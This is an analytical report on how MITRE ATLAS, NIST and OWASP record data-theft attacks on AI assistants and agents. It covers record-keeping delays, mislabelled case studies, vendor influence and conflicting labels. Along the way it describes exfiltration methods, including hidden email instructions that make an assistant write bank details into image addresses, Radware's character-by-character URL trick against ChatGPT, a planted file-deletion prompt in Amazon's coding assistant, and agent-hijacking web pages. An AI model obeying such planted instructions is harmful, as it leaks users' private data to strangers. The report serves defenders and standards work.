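The July 2026 file contains 68 case studies, of which 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, says that the case studies "document real-world attacks", but only the incidents, about a quarter of the total, fit that description.

Many have nothing to do with language models. The earliest include attacks on malware detectors and face recognition. In 18 case studies, private data reached an attacker through a model's output or one of its tools:

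| Target | Who carried it out | Date in ATLAS | Date of record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathGPT | Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp | 28 Jan 2023 | 1 Mar 2023 | 32 days |
| Bing Chat | Kai Greshake | 2023 | 30 Oct 2023 | Unclear |
| ChatGPT with a browsing plugin | Johann Rehberger | May 2023 | 30 Oct 2023 | About 5 months |
| Email assistant (Morris II) | Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi | 5 Mar 2024 | 14 Mar 2025 | 374 days |
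| Google Bard | Johann Rehberger | 23 Nov 2023 | 22 Apr 2025 | 516 days |
| Slack AI | PromptArmor | 20 Aug 2024 | 7 Nov 2025 | 444 days |
| Copilot Studio agent | Zenity | June 2025 | 7 Nov 2025 | About 5 months |
| Jira | Cato Networks | 19 June 2025 | 7 Nov 2025 | 141 days |
| Cursor | Backslash | 24 June 2025 | 30 Jan 2026 | 220 days |
| ClawdBot, now OpenClaw | Jamieson O'Reilly | 25 Jan 2026 | 6 Feb 2026 | 12 days |
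| Postmark email tool | Unknown criminal | Sept 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | About 6 months |
| Agents using a remote tool | Invariant Labs | 1 Apr 2025 | 31 Mar 2026 | 364 days |
| Lenovo's chatbot | Cybernews | 18 Aug 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 315 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Aim Labs | May 2025 | 30 June 2026 | About 13 months |
| Google Gemini | SafeBreach | 6 Aug 2025 | 31 July 2026 | 359 days |
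| Downloadable models with altered templates | Pillar Security and Fujitsu | June 2025 | 31 July 2026 | About 13 months |
| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | Radware | 25 Sept 2025 | 31 July 2026 | 309 days |
| Claude Code on GitHub | Microsoft | 5 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 56 days |

The total excludes AIKatz, in which malware stole the token that kept the user logged in, and a case in which malware used Grok and Copilot only to relay data it had already taken. It includes MathGPT, a public maths tool that revealed its own developer's API key. A count limited to thefts that began with instructions planted for someone else's assistant would be a little lower.

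Seventeen of the 18 are exercises. None of the five exercises from before August 2024 came from a security company, but at least ten of the twelve since then did. That count treats Microsoft's security researchers as a security company. The other two came from the news site Cybernews and from O'Reilly, whom MITRE lists by name only.

The one incident in the table involved a connector that let AI agents use Postmark, a service that sends email for companies. Someone published it as "postmark-mcp", a name Postmark had not registered. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) The first versions worked as advertised, and the connector reached more than 1,000 downloads a week. The publisher then released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher's own address.

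In the Postmark case, a malicious tool leaked users' emails without any prompt injection, while the agent did what its user asked. A model that resisted every planted instruction would not have reduced the leak. MITRE labels the theft AML.T0086, which by its own definitions is enough to make that technique "realized". The case doesn't show that criminals have been hijacking agents and making them email out data, as Zenity did in its Copilot Studio demonstration, though a reader could easily take "realized" to mean that.

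Only two of the 18 incidents clearly involve instructions planted for someone else's AI, and both attempts failed. One was malware containing a message meant to make AI scanners call it harmless, but the message had no effect on the models Check Point tested. In the other, an attacker inserted a prompt into an update of Amazon's programming assistant, telling it to delete users' files. Amazon said the code never ran because of a syntax error. The case study quotes this statement in its summary, but the last step describes the agent deleting the files, so an analysis based only on the steps would wrongly count the attack as successful.

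MITRE also uses the word "incident" inconsistently for cases where researchers reached other people's data. It called it an incident when researchers from the firm spiderSilk got into the private code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, but an exercise when O'Reilly read the passwords and keys of strangers whose ClawdBot agents were exposed on the internet.

MITRE records attacks that only use AI as a tool in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government agencies. ATT&CK suits this case better than OWASP's label of excessive agency. But the same release also added techniques that focus on AI, so the boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS is not fixed.

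### From disclosure to record

For the 12 thefts with an exact date, the median delay before MITRE created a record was 312 days, or about ten months. The delay was 444 days for the Slack AI theft and 516 days for the Bard theft. For a related attack, in which Zenity made Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user the wrong bank details for a payment, the delay was 218 days, from 8 August 2024 to 14 March 2025.

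These figures are approximate because the dates in ATLAS do not all refer to the same kind of event. MITRE dates the Bard attack to November 2023, a month after Google fixed it, but dates EchoLeak to May 2025, a month before Aim Labs disclosed it. An error of a few weeks matters little in a delay of 516 days, but it would matter for the shortest delays.

Some of the delay came from MITRE releasing case studies in batches. It created nine on 7 November 2025, including those on Slack AI, Copilot Studio and Jira. The delay was less than five months for the Jira attack and almost fifteen for the Slack attack. MITRE also lacked some of the necessary categories. It added RAG Credential Harvesting, the label for step S06 of the Slack attack, to ATLAS only in September 2025. An earlier case study would have needed a vaguer label for that step, though MITRE could have revised the study later, as it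 has done with many others.

MITRE now issues monthly releases, but the delays have not clearly become shorter. Of the six thefts it recorded in June and July 2026, five had waited ten months or more. The sixth, a flaw that Microsoft found in the GitHub version of Claude Code, was recorded after 56 days. MITRE seems to be working through a backlog while also recording some new attacks promptly. Adding old cases is useful but raises the average delay, and the average excludes cases that MITRE never records.

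Several well-known attacks still had no case study in the July release, including PromptArmor's on Superhuman, Notion AI and Claude Cowork, and Noma Security's on Salesforce. PromptArmor's only attack with a case study was the one on Slack AI.

A late record does less harm than a late repair because the researchers' articles are already public, but the delay matters more to people who rely on ATLAS to plan their tests. In the ZombieAgent attack, Radware got around OpenAI's restrictions on web addresses by giving ChatGPT a ready-made address for each character and having it open them in an order that spelled out the stolen data. MITRE dates the attack to September 2025 but did not record it until 31 July 2026. That same month, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had stolen data from Claude with nearly the same trick. An earlier case study might have prompted someone at Anthropic to test for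 it, although staff there could also have read about it elsewhere.

### Zenity's techniques

The largest single addition for AI agents came from MITRE's work with Zenity in autumn 2025. Vectra AI and others count 14 techniques, but MITRE's release notes list 15, including sub-techniques. The counts probably differ because 14 of the 15 are numbered consecutively, from AML.T0080 to AML.T0086, while the other is a new sub-technique of the existing prompt injection entry.

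The additions cover an attack on an agent from start to finish. An attacker can find out what data the agent holds, which tools it has and what triggers it, then collect data through those tools and send it out through another. Other additions cover false entries in an agent's memory and changes to its settings.

Zenity's own attack on the Copilot Studio agent fits these categories closely. MITRE divides it into 14 steps, eight of which use techniques or sub-techniques from the release that Zenity helped to write. Later case studies suggest that the categories also describe what others were finding, not just Zenity's own research. Cato's attack on Jira, Backslash's on Cursor, PromptArmor's on Slack AI and the Postmark theft each use at least one of the new techniques, and Zenity carried out none of them.

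Zenity contributed again to the first update of 2026. The new techniques included stealing login details through an agent's tools (AML.T0098), planting false data where those tools will find it (AML.T0099) and "AI Agent Clickbait" (AML.T0100), which lures an agent that browses the web into clicking or copying something harmful. Zenity illustrates the clickbait technique with an invented company whose agent researches suppliers. Rehberger had already shown something similar in May 2025, using a web page to get Claude's computer-using agent to copy and run a command.

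Zenity also contributed a case study of SesameOp, a spying program that Microsoft had found on a victim's computer. The program received commands through OpenAI's servers, and its traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. The attack was real, but it is another case where the attacker used an AI service without stealing from its users.

### OpenClaw within two weeks

In early 2026 MITRE showed that it could work much faster. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. Researchers published four attacks on it between 25 January and 3 February, and MITRE had a case study of each by 6 February:

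- O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels exposed on the internet, some without a password. He read the login details stored in them, and one agent gave him more when he typed a command into its chat.
- O'Reilly also published a skill containing hidden instructions. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it in eight hours, though all it did was contact his server and warn them.
- The firm DepthFirst built a link that stole the agent's access token, turned off its requests for permission and ran commands on the victim's computer.
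- The firm HiddenLayer planted instructions in a web page that made the agent check the attackers' server for new orders whenever its user greeted it.

Sundar (2026) announced the results on 9 February in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. MITRE's team had mapped the attacks to techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because a defence against a step shared by several attacks could stop them all. Sundar calls the attacks "incidents", while the data file labels all four as exercises.

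The four case studies show both the appeal of this method and its main risk, which is that a wrong label can change the conclusion. The first attack is mislabeled as indirect prompt injection. O'Reilly typed his commands straight into the agent's chat and, according to the case study, prompted it "directly". With that label, indirect injection appears in three of the four attacks, which would make it an obvious chokepoint. With the right label, only two would depend on planted instructions, and a filter for such instructions would look much less valuable. A password on the control panel would have done more than that filter against the first attack.

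The case study of the malicious skill has a similar problem. Its summary says that the skill ran in ClawdBot, but its steps describe Claude Code, a different agent. MITRE revised the case study in July without removing the contradiction. Mistakes like these are acceptable in a warning published within days, while thousands of people are installing a new agent. But they should not stay in the file for months, particularly if MITRE uses the labels to decide which defences matter most.

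### The firms behind the catalogue

Much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. The Center's member organisations pay for its research. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them for their contributions to the latest phase, which ended with the April 2026 updates. Some, such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, sell security products. Others, including five banks and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, mostly defend their own systems. The project also produced a method for publishing rapid reports on major events, and software that lets companies rehearse a prompt injection against their own chatbots.

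ATLAS would contain far less about data theft without such firms. It grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to 68 ten months later. Many of the new ones concern agents, which companies were adopting quickly. MITRE would have needed a large research staff to find all these attacks itself.

The firms also gain from the arrangement. On the page about its contributions, Zenity tells security managers that traditional controls are no longer enough and that they need security designed for agents, which Zenity sells. It adds that buyers increasingly judge products by how well they match ATLAS. A company that helps write the categories has a head start in matching them, though competitors can use the same categories because MITRE publishes them for free.

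Microsoft contributes to the project, makes the Copilot products that researchers attack, and submits flaws that its own staff find in other companies' products. MITRE recorded Microsoft's finding about Claude Code after 56 days, but took about a year to record EchoLeak, the best-known flaw in Microsoft's own assistant. This difference is weak evidence of favouritism, because EchoLeak came out before MITRE moved to monthly releases, and MITRE also took ten months to record Radware's attack on ChatGPT. MITRE recorded another flaw, which Microsoft's researchers had found in Microsoft's own software for building agents, after 54 days.

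A more serious weakness is that MITRE depends on the discoverers for its facts. Among the 17 exercises involving data theft, only EchoLeak's references include an account of the attack by someone other than its discoverers. The references for the other 16 are the discoverers' articles, papers and posts, or background material. The attacks probably worked, since several of the products' makers fixed the flaws. But if a firm exaggerated how easy its attack was, or left out how often it had failed, the error could pass into ATLAS, where it would look like MITRE's own finding.

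Outsiders can at least check MITRE's work. Anyone who reads the data file can find the wrong label in the OpenClaw case and the deletion that never happened in the Amazon case, and anyone can propose a correction. MITRE could also state in each case study who, apart from the discoverer, has confirmed the attack. In many cases this would take one line, because the maker's fix is already public.

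## NIST: how findings enter government guidance

NIST's AI guidance describes types of attack and rarely names the product that leaked data, so it has no equivalent of the ATLAS case studies. NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, where a flaw with a CVE number gets an entry. A researcher's finding can influence the AI guidance in four ways. NIST's authors may cite it, someone may submit it during a public comment period, someone may raise it at a workshop, or NIST's staff may test the same kind of attack, as its AI centre did with agent hijacking.

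### The documents and their status

Several NIST publications bear on data theft from AI applications, and half of those in this table are unfinished.

| Publication | Purpose | Latest version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy (AI 100-2) | Naming and classifying attacks | March 2025 | Final |
| Next edition of the taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | The same, with a focus on agents | 9 November 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
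| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Managing the risks of generative AI | July 2024 | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Fitting AI into a security programme | 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlays for SP 800-53 | Choosing specific safeguards | Partial outline, January 2026 | In development |
| Key practices for incidents | Responding when an agent acts without instructions | October 2026 | Version 1.0 |

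NIST's newest documents use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to make this change, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An "SI system" in a recent NIST draft can therefore be an ordinary email assistant. NIST did not change its older documents, so anyone searching its website has to try both terms.

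The Generative AI Profile is a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. It covers twelve risks and discusses prompt injection under information security. NIST notes that researchers have shown that indirect injections can be used to steal proprietary data, and it suggests testing systems against prompt injection. The profile doesn't explain how the data leaves the system, so developers need another source for that.

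*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists results that a security programme should achieve, such as giving each user and program only the permissions it needs. The draft profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The theft from Ruth's mailbox belongs in the first area and the AI-assisted break-in at Mexican government agencies belongs in the third, a difference that OWASP's labels had blurred.

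A company that took the framework's rule on permissions seriously would ask why one assistant needs to read the whole archive and also write to strangers. But its developers would not learn from such a general rule that an image can carry data out. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is also still an "initial preliminary draft", in which NIST asked for comments on the profile's planned direction. NIST intended to release the first formal draft during 2026.

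### Data theft in the attack taxonomy

The taxonomy gives developers the most information about data theft. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, make it misbehave, steal private information, or get around limits on its use. It also classifies them by what the attacker can control. The stranger who emails Ruth has only "resource control", the ability to change something that the model will read.

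NIST gives each type of attack a number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under three of the four goals because a planted instruction can disrupt a service or produce a false summary as well as steal data. Two other types also involve theft. NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", covers a model that leaks information from mailboxes, files or databases it can reach. One example, almost exactly Ruth's case, is a model built into an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. NISTAML.036 covers a model that persuades users to reveal personal information and then passes it on.

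In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these attacks to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers that comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that one does, however. They warn that current defences do not stop every technique, and that application designers may therefore want to assume injections will succeed.

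It offers two designs based on that assumption. One uses several models with different permissions, and the other lets models deal with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. Ruth's supplier could combine them. One model, with no tools, would read the stranger's email and choose a label from a fixed list, such as "question about fees". A second model, which can search the archive, would receive only the label. If the first model wrote a free summary instead, that summary could carry the stranger's instructions to the second model.

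The taxonomy mentions that attackers can use images in a chatbot's answer to steal data, but its list of defences against indirect injection does not include blocking those images or checking links. Most makers adopted these measures after researchers showed them a leak. A developer could infer them from a general warning that the model's output may be used to fill in part of a web page, but a direct recommendation would have been more useful.

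### Whose findings NIST cites

The taxonomy's passages on stealing users' data draw on four of the roughly 450 works in its bibliography. Greshake and colleagues' paper supplies most of the examples. The other three works describe Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT through a browsing plugin, Roman Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT using images, and an attack on the writing service Writer.com by PromptArmor and Kai Greshake. All four date from 2023.

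| Finding | How NIST uses it | Age when NIST approved the edition |
|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues' paper | Forwarding email; persuading a user to reveal a name | Over 14 months |
| Samoilenko's image attack | Stealing data through images in an answer | Over 14 months |
| Rehberger's plugin attack | A third party stealing information from the model's context | 22 months |
| PromptArmor and Greshake's Writer.com attack | Sending a user's uploaded data to an attacker's web address | Over 14 months |

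Two of these findings were already in the previous edition, so their ages are longer than the time NIST took to include them. NIST (2024) had cited Greshake and colleagues throughout its section on indirect injection and described an invisible single-pixel image that sent a user's chat to an attacker. NIST took less than a year to include each finding.

PromptArmor's finding counts as included because NIST cites it in the bibliography, though a citation is weaker recognition than a case study in ATLAS. NIST's text refers to those behind the Writer.com attack only as "researchers", so readers have to look up the reference to learn which product leaked or who discovered the flaw. Readers also cannot tell from the passage whether the company fixed it. These omissions are reasonable in a taxonomy, because the technique still matters after the product has changed, but a buyer could not use the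 citation to judge Writer.com.

The edition does not list PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI under the firm's name. Vassilev and colleagues record that they consulted Rehberger's article on 18 August 2024, two days before PromptArmor published the attack. They were still consulting sources in December, including ATLAS, so they had time to add it. OWASP cited the attack in its November 2024 list. MITRE created its case study a year after OWASP's list, when the NIST edition was also already out.

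The omission did little harm to the classification, because a taxonomy needs a clear example of each technique and the Writer.com attack already showed a model putting private data into a web address. The more serious omission is in the taxonomy's sentence on images, which does not warn that an attacker can collect data through an approved domain. Rehberger had shown in 2023 that this was possible in Bard, through a Google domain on the approved list. A developer could therefore read the sentence, restrict images to trusted domains and believe the problem was solved.

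NIST also draws on the other frameworks. The bibliography cites four ATLAS mitigations, such as limiting how many queries a user can send, but these protect a model from people who try to study or copy it, not from planted instructions. It also cites AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that NIST's AI centre used in its hijacking tests. Hamin prepared the new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), and had co-written the 2025 edition while working at that centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. She could therefore add test results to the taxonomy without an outside submission. The 2025 edition warns that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time or luck could do, which closely fits the centre's finding that newly written attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones.

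### What changed between editions

The 2024 edition mostly recommended ways to improve the model or filter its input. These included training with human feedback, removing instructions from retrieved text, using a second model as a moderator, and looking for unusual patterns inside the model. The edition concluded that no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" existed. The 2025 edition kept some of these ideas but also advised developers to design applications on the assumption that injections will happen. That was the most useful change for preventing data theft, because developers can follow this advice even if no one ever builds a model that resists every attack.

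The 2025 edition also added a section on agents, which warns that a hijacked agent could run code or steal data from its environment. Vassilev and colleagues described research on agent security as being in its early stages. That description was fair in March 2025, but most of the attacks on agents in ATLAS came later.

A reader who didn't already know how the attack worked would learn less from NIST's 2025 description than from its 2024 one. In 2024 NIST explained that the image could be a single invisible pixel, but in 2025 it mentioned only that attackers might exploit "features like markdown image rendering".

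In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on the 2024 edition, Willison objected that NIST treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition also introduced a broader category, the "direct prompting attack", that includes both jailbreaks and direct injections, though there is no evidence that his criticism prompted this. The change separates users who want forbidden answers from outsiders who steal users' data, although a passage on system prompts still describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak.

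The third edition is now open for comment. According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them. It is the first edition that could include EchoLeak, which Aim Labs disclosed three months after NIST approved the previous one. The new abstract is almost the same as the 2025 one, with "AI" changed to "SI", so a security team that reads only the abstract could easily conclude that nothing important had changed.

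### Comments, workshops and authors

Vassilev and colleagues thank the people and organisations who commented on their draft, without naming them, and call the comments and suggested references "essential". Readers can't tell whether PromptArmor suggested its own article or one of the authors found it. According to the document, all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist or researcher could ask NIST for them. Publishing the comments with the final edition would make such a request unnecessary and show which firms had influenced the text.

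Workshops have had a clearer effect. NIST started the overlays project because participants in a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile asked for more practical guidance, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Anyone can join the project's discussions on Slack. NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 to discuss the profile and the overlays. These channels let small research firms give NIST their views, but favour companies that can pay staff to attend meetings and read drafts.

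Findings can also enter NIST guidance through the people who write it. The Cyber AI Profile has nine authors, seven of whom work for MITRE. One of the seven, Marissa Dotter, also works on ATLAS. The writing team therefore probably knows the ATLAS case studies well, though this does not prove that any case study changed the draft.

Two of the six people who wrote the 2025 taxonomy worked for Cisco, which sells AI security products and promoted the new edition on its blog. One of the tools the taxonomy cites for detecting harmful input is AI Firewall, made by Robust Intelligence, a company Cisco had bought in 2024. This apparent conflict of interest gave Cisco only a small advantage, because the taxonomy cites competing tools in the same sentence and warns that attackers can fool such detectors, which may also fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. NIST adds that naming a product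 is not an endorsement.

In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published a request for information on how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. A security firm could use the request to send its findings directly to the people who test agents. But the request only gathers material for later work and doesn't yet give a company such as Ruth's guidance on how to set up its assistant.

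### Would a standard control have stopped the leak?

The overlays should eventually be more practical. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: AI assistants, predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

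The assistant and agent overlays would be the most relevant to data theft, but NIST has worked on predictive AI first. As of 20 October 2026, the project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline for predictive AI, but no draft for assistants or agents. In the outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST asks for suggestions of further controls. Researchers could also suggest controls for the assistant overlay when it appears.

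SC-7(5), a control already in the catalogue, might have helped. It requires an organisation to deny network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. Applied to the images in an assistant's answers, it would have stopped Rehberger's original attack on ChatGPT, because his server would not have been on the list of exceptions. The rule would have to apply in the user's browser, though, since the browser requests the image. An agency that enforced it only on its office network would leave employees exposed when they worked from home.

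The same control did not stop the attack on Superhuman, which already had a deny-by-default rule. The attack sent the stolen emails out through Google Forms, which is on a domain the rule allowed. An auditor checking for the rule would have found it and approved it.

EchoLeak would have been even harder to stop this way, because the data left through a Teams address that belonged to Microsoft. A company that used Teams could hardly block that address, and Microsoft controlled the list of domains from which Copilot could load images. The control would have helped only if Microsoft had checked what each permitted address could do with a request, as well as who owned it.

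Another control, SC-7(10), addresses the problem more directly by requiring an organisation to prevent data exfiltration and to test regularly whether data can get out. A tester with Superhuman's list of permitted domains might well have realised that data could leave through Google Forms. Testing can miss ways out, but it would at least check whether the restriction worked. If NIST includes this control in the assistant overlay, it could use the published attacks on Bard, Superhuman and Copilot as examples of what to test.

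### Thefts that do not count as "control incidents"

In October 2026, NIST's AI centre, the National Security Agency and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It sets out ten practices, including monitoring agents, keeping evidence, notifying the government and informing the public. A company that followed them would be better able to discover a theft and warn the people affected.

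But the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breaks the operator's rules. It expressly excludes actions that an "adversarial source" directed. If Ruth's assistant sent her archive to a stranger without being told to, that could be a control incident, but not if it was following a hidden paragraph in the stranger's email, even though her clients would lose the same data.

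The definition suits guidance about agents that get out of control, and ordinary security procedures already cover attacks by outsiders. But a company may not know at first which has happened. The log might show only that the agent sent the files, and finding a planted instruction would require checking everything the agent had read. It would be safer to apply the practices on evidence and notification before deciding whether the definition fits. Any later count of control incidents will also exclude successful prompt injections by design.

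### "Generative AI's greatest security flaw"

Security companies cite NIST for a much stronger statement than any in its guidance. Cohesity's *AI Prompt Injection* states that NIST "has classified" indirect prompt injection as "generative AI's greatest security flaw". In an interview for BCS, Britain's institute for computing professionals, the cybersecurity specialist Daniel Iwugo attributes the same phrase to NIST when explaining why organisations should take the attack seriously.

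The phrase does not appear in the sections on indirect prompt injection in either the 2024 or the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy. It would be out of place there, because the taxonomy classifies attacks without ranking them. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on its circumstances.

The mistake probably comes from an article on IBM's website about the 2024 edition. In *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, Swaney (2024) wrote on 19 March 2024 that indirect prompt injection was "widely believed to be generative AI's greatest security flaw". Swaney, a freelance technology writer, did not attribute this belief to NIST. But the previous sentence reports what "NIST notes", and the article's full title ends with "NIST report". A hurried reader could easily have taken the whole paragraph as a summary of NIST's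 views.

People were making this argument before Swaney's article, and without needing NIST's authority. Lifeboat's *Generative AI's Biggest Security Flaw Is Not Easy to Fix* (2023) reposts a September 2023 WIRED article on prompt injection with the same headline. The repost is dated 8 September, four months before NIST's 2024 edition. WIRED is the earliest known source of the description, and Swaney's article is the earliest known source of the version with "greatest". IST's *Expert Analysis* shows that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, later used that version as the title of an analysis.

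The wrong attribution matters because it presents a journalist's headline as an official finding, and a manager may reasonably give more weight to a government institute than to a magazine or a company that sells security products. NIST did conclude in 2024 that no foolproof defence existed, which would have supported Cohesity's advice almost as well. Cohesity's page also wrongly describes EchoLeak as an attack in which the victim opens a document and asks Copilot to summarise it. Ravia's team needed only an unopened email and a question on a related subject.

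### Is the guidance too slow?

NIST has published editions of its guidance about as often as OWASP. NIST's first two editions on generative AI came 14 months apart, and the new draft followed almost 20 months later. OWASP took about 21 months to replace its 2025 list. NIST's current taxonomy relies on thefts from 2023, and researchers have since attacked dozens of newer products.

Stability also helps people who buy software. If a government department signs a three-year contract for an assistant and requires the supplier to test it against NISTAML.039, both sides can look up what that number meant when they signed. ATLAS offers more detail and newer attacks, but MITRE updates it every month, so the contract would have to specify a release. Otherwise, the supplier's obligations could change after it had agreed on a price.

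NIST had this kind of use in mind. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the new index would make it easier for companies to build products that check compliance. However, the index omits two numbers that appear in the text, both for attacks that interrupt a service. NIST also found an error on the index's first page in June 2025, according to the edition's status page, and left the correction for a future revision. More importantly, the taxonomy sets no test that a product must pass, so if a supplier claims to "cover" NISTAML.039, the buyer still has to ask what the supplier tried and how often the attack succeeded.

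Recent name changes have made the guidance less stable than it should be. The taxonomy has moved from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, the overlays have a new title, and the term for the technology has changed. NIST kept the old documents online, so readers can still follow contracts that cite them, but a buyer who searches for the old number could miss the new draft.

The strongest argument that NIST moves too slowly concerns the overlays. Federal agencies have been adopting assistants and agents while the guidance on securing them is still at the planning stage. Fourteen months after the concept paper, NIST had not published a draft overlay for either. A short interim version with a few controls on outgoing requests would have been more useful to those agencies than a complete overlay that arrives after they have chosen their products.

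The taxonomy's defences leave out images and links, and speed does not explain the omission. NIST had known about the image attack since at least January 2024, and the remedy was already in use. A recommendation to treat every image and link in a model's answer as a possible outgoing message would have needed no revision when researchers moved from ChatGPT to Superhuman and Copilot. If the new draft still lacks this recommendation, anyone can propose it to NIST until 18 December.

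## Whether one flaw gets the same label everywhere

A security firm can label a flaw with OWASP, ATLAS and NIST categories as soon as it finds it, without telling any of the three organisations. This is mapping, and it records only the firm's opinion of where the flaw belongs. A flaw is included in a framework only when the organisation responsible for that framework cites the finding, records it as a case study or changes the text because of it. Anyone can look for evidence of inclusion in the framework's documents or data.

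### PromptArmor's claims

On its page about the OWASP list, PromptArmor writes that every supplier report "maps findings" across all ten categories. It also advertises "10 / 10" categories covered and lists OWASP, NIST and MITRE under "Frameworks mapped". All three statements describe mapping and are accurately worded, but a hurried buyer could mistake "10 / 10" for a score from OWASP. Outsiders would need a full supplier report to check even the mapping.

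PromptArmor goes further on its page about ATLAS, where it claims its work is included by inviting readers to see how MITRE "leverages PromptArmor insights". The page gives no case number, but MITRE's case study of the Slack AI attack confirms the claim for that attack. It is the only attack reported by PromptArmor that has a case study in the July 2026 data file.

The same page lists OWASP's Top 10 next to ATLAS under "Case Studies", without explaining what OWASP did. The Top 10's 2025 entry on excessive agency cites the Slack AI article, so readers can confirm this inclusion too. For NIST, PromptArmor advertises only a mapping, although NIST's 2025 taxonomy cites PromptArmor's Writer.com attack.

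### One theft, several labels

Suppose Ruth's supplier stops her assistant from sending mail but still lets it put images in its answers. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions to find clients' bank details in other messages and write them into the address of an image. When Ruth asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant includes that image in its answer. Her browser loads the image, and the stranger's server receives the details. The attack on Superhuman worked in much the same way.

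At least three entries on OWASP's 2026 list apply. The hidden instructions are prompt injection (LLM01), the loss of the bank details is sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), and the unchecked image is improper output handling (LLM10). Analysts could disagree about whether excessive agency (LLM03) also applies. The assistant could search Ruth's whole archive when she had asked only about new mail, but she had bought it to search her archive.

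The LLM10 label would have been harder to justify before August 2026. The entry was then OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which was mainly about output that lets an attacker run code or misuse another system, and loading an image runs no code. The 2026 edition mentions programs that load outside content automatically, so the same flaw in the same product could gain a label when the new edition came out.

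ATLAS needs several techniques, in this order:

1. The stranger writes the hidden instructions: LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), under Resource Development.
2. The stranger reaches the model by emailing Ruth: AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), under AI Model Access.
3. The model follows the instructions: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), under Execution.
4. The assistant finds the bank details in other emails: Data from AI Services (AML.T0085), under Collection.
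5. The browser loads the image: LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), under Exfiltration.

This sequence follows how MITRE classified the Slack AI attack, and an analyst who knew only the definitions might not choose the same one. MITRE defines Execution as an attempt to run "malicious code", but the stranger's paragraph is ordinary English. MITRE's definition of Exfiltration begins with the theft of "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system", which doesn't describe a client's bank details, though the longer explanation also covers data stolen from a network.

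CWE is supposed to identify what the developer got wrong. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which maps OWASP's 2025 risks to CWE types, treats the OWASP categories as high-level threats and the CWE types as their root causes. In Ruth's case, an analyst could choose CWE-1427 (the model's input) or CWE-1426 (its output). Another option is CWE-200, an old, general entry for exposed information. CWE discourages using it for individual flaws because exposure is a result, not a cause, but analysts still do.

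NIST's 2025 taxonomy offers indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039). Both fit.

Three competent analysts could each choose a different row of this table:

| What the analyst sees as the main problem | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | CWE | NIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeyed a stranger | LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 | CWE-1427 | NISTAML.015 |
| The application displayed an image without checking its address | LLM10 | AML.T0077 | CWE-1426 | No separate type |
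| Private mail reached the stranger | LLM02 | No single technique | CWE-200, discouraged | NISTAML.039 |

The disagreement does no harm if analysts can record all three rows. If a form has room for only one label, that label may determine what the supplier fixes. A supplier told that the flaw is LLM01 might spend months making its model more resistant, while one told that it is LLM10 could block outside images within days.

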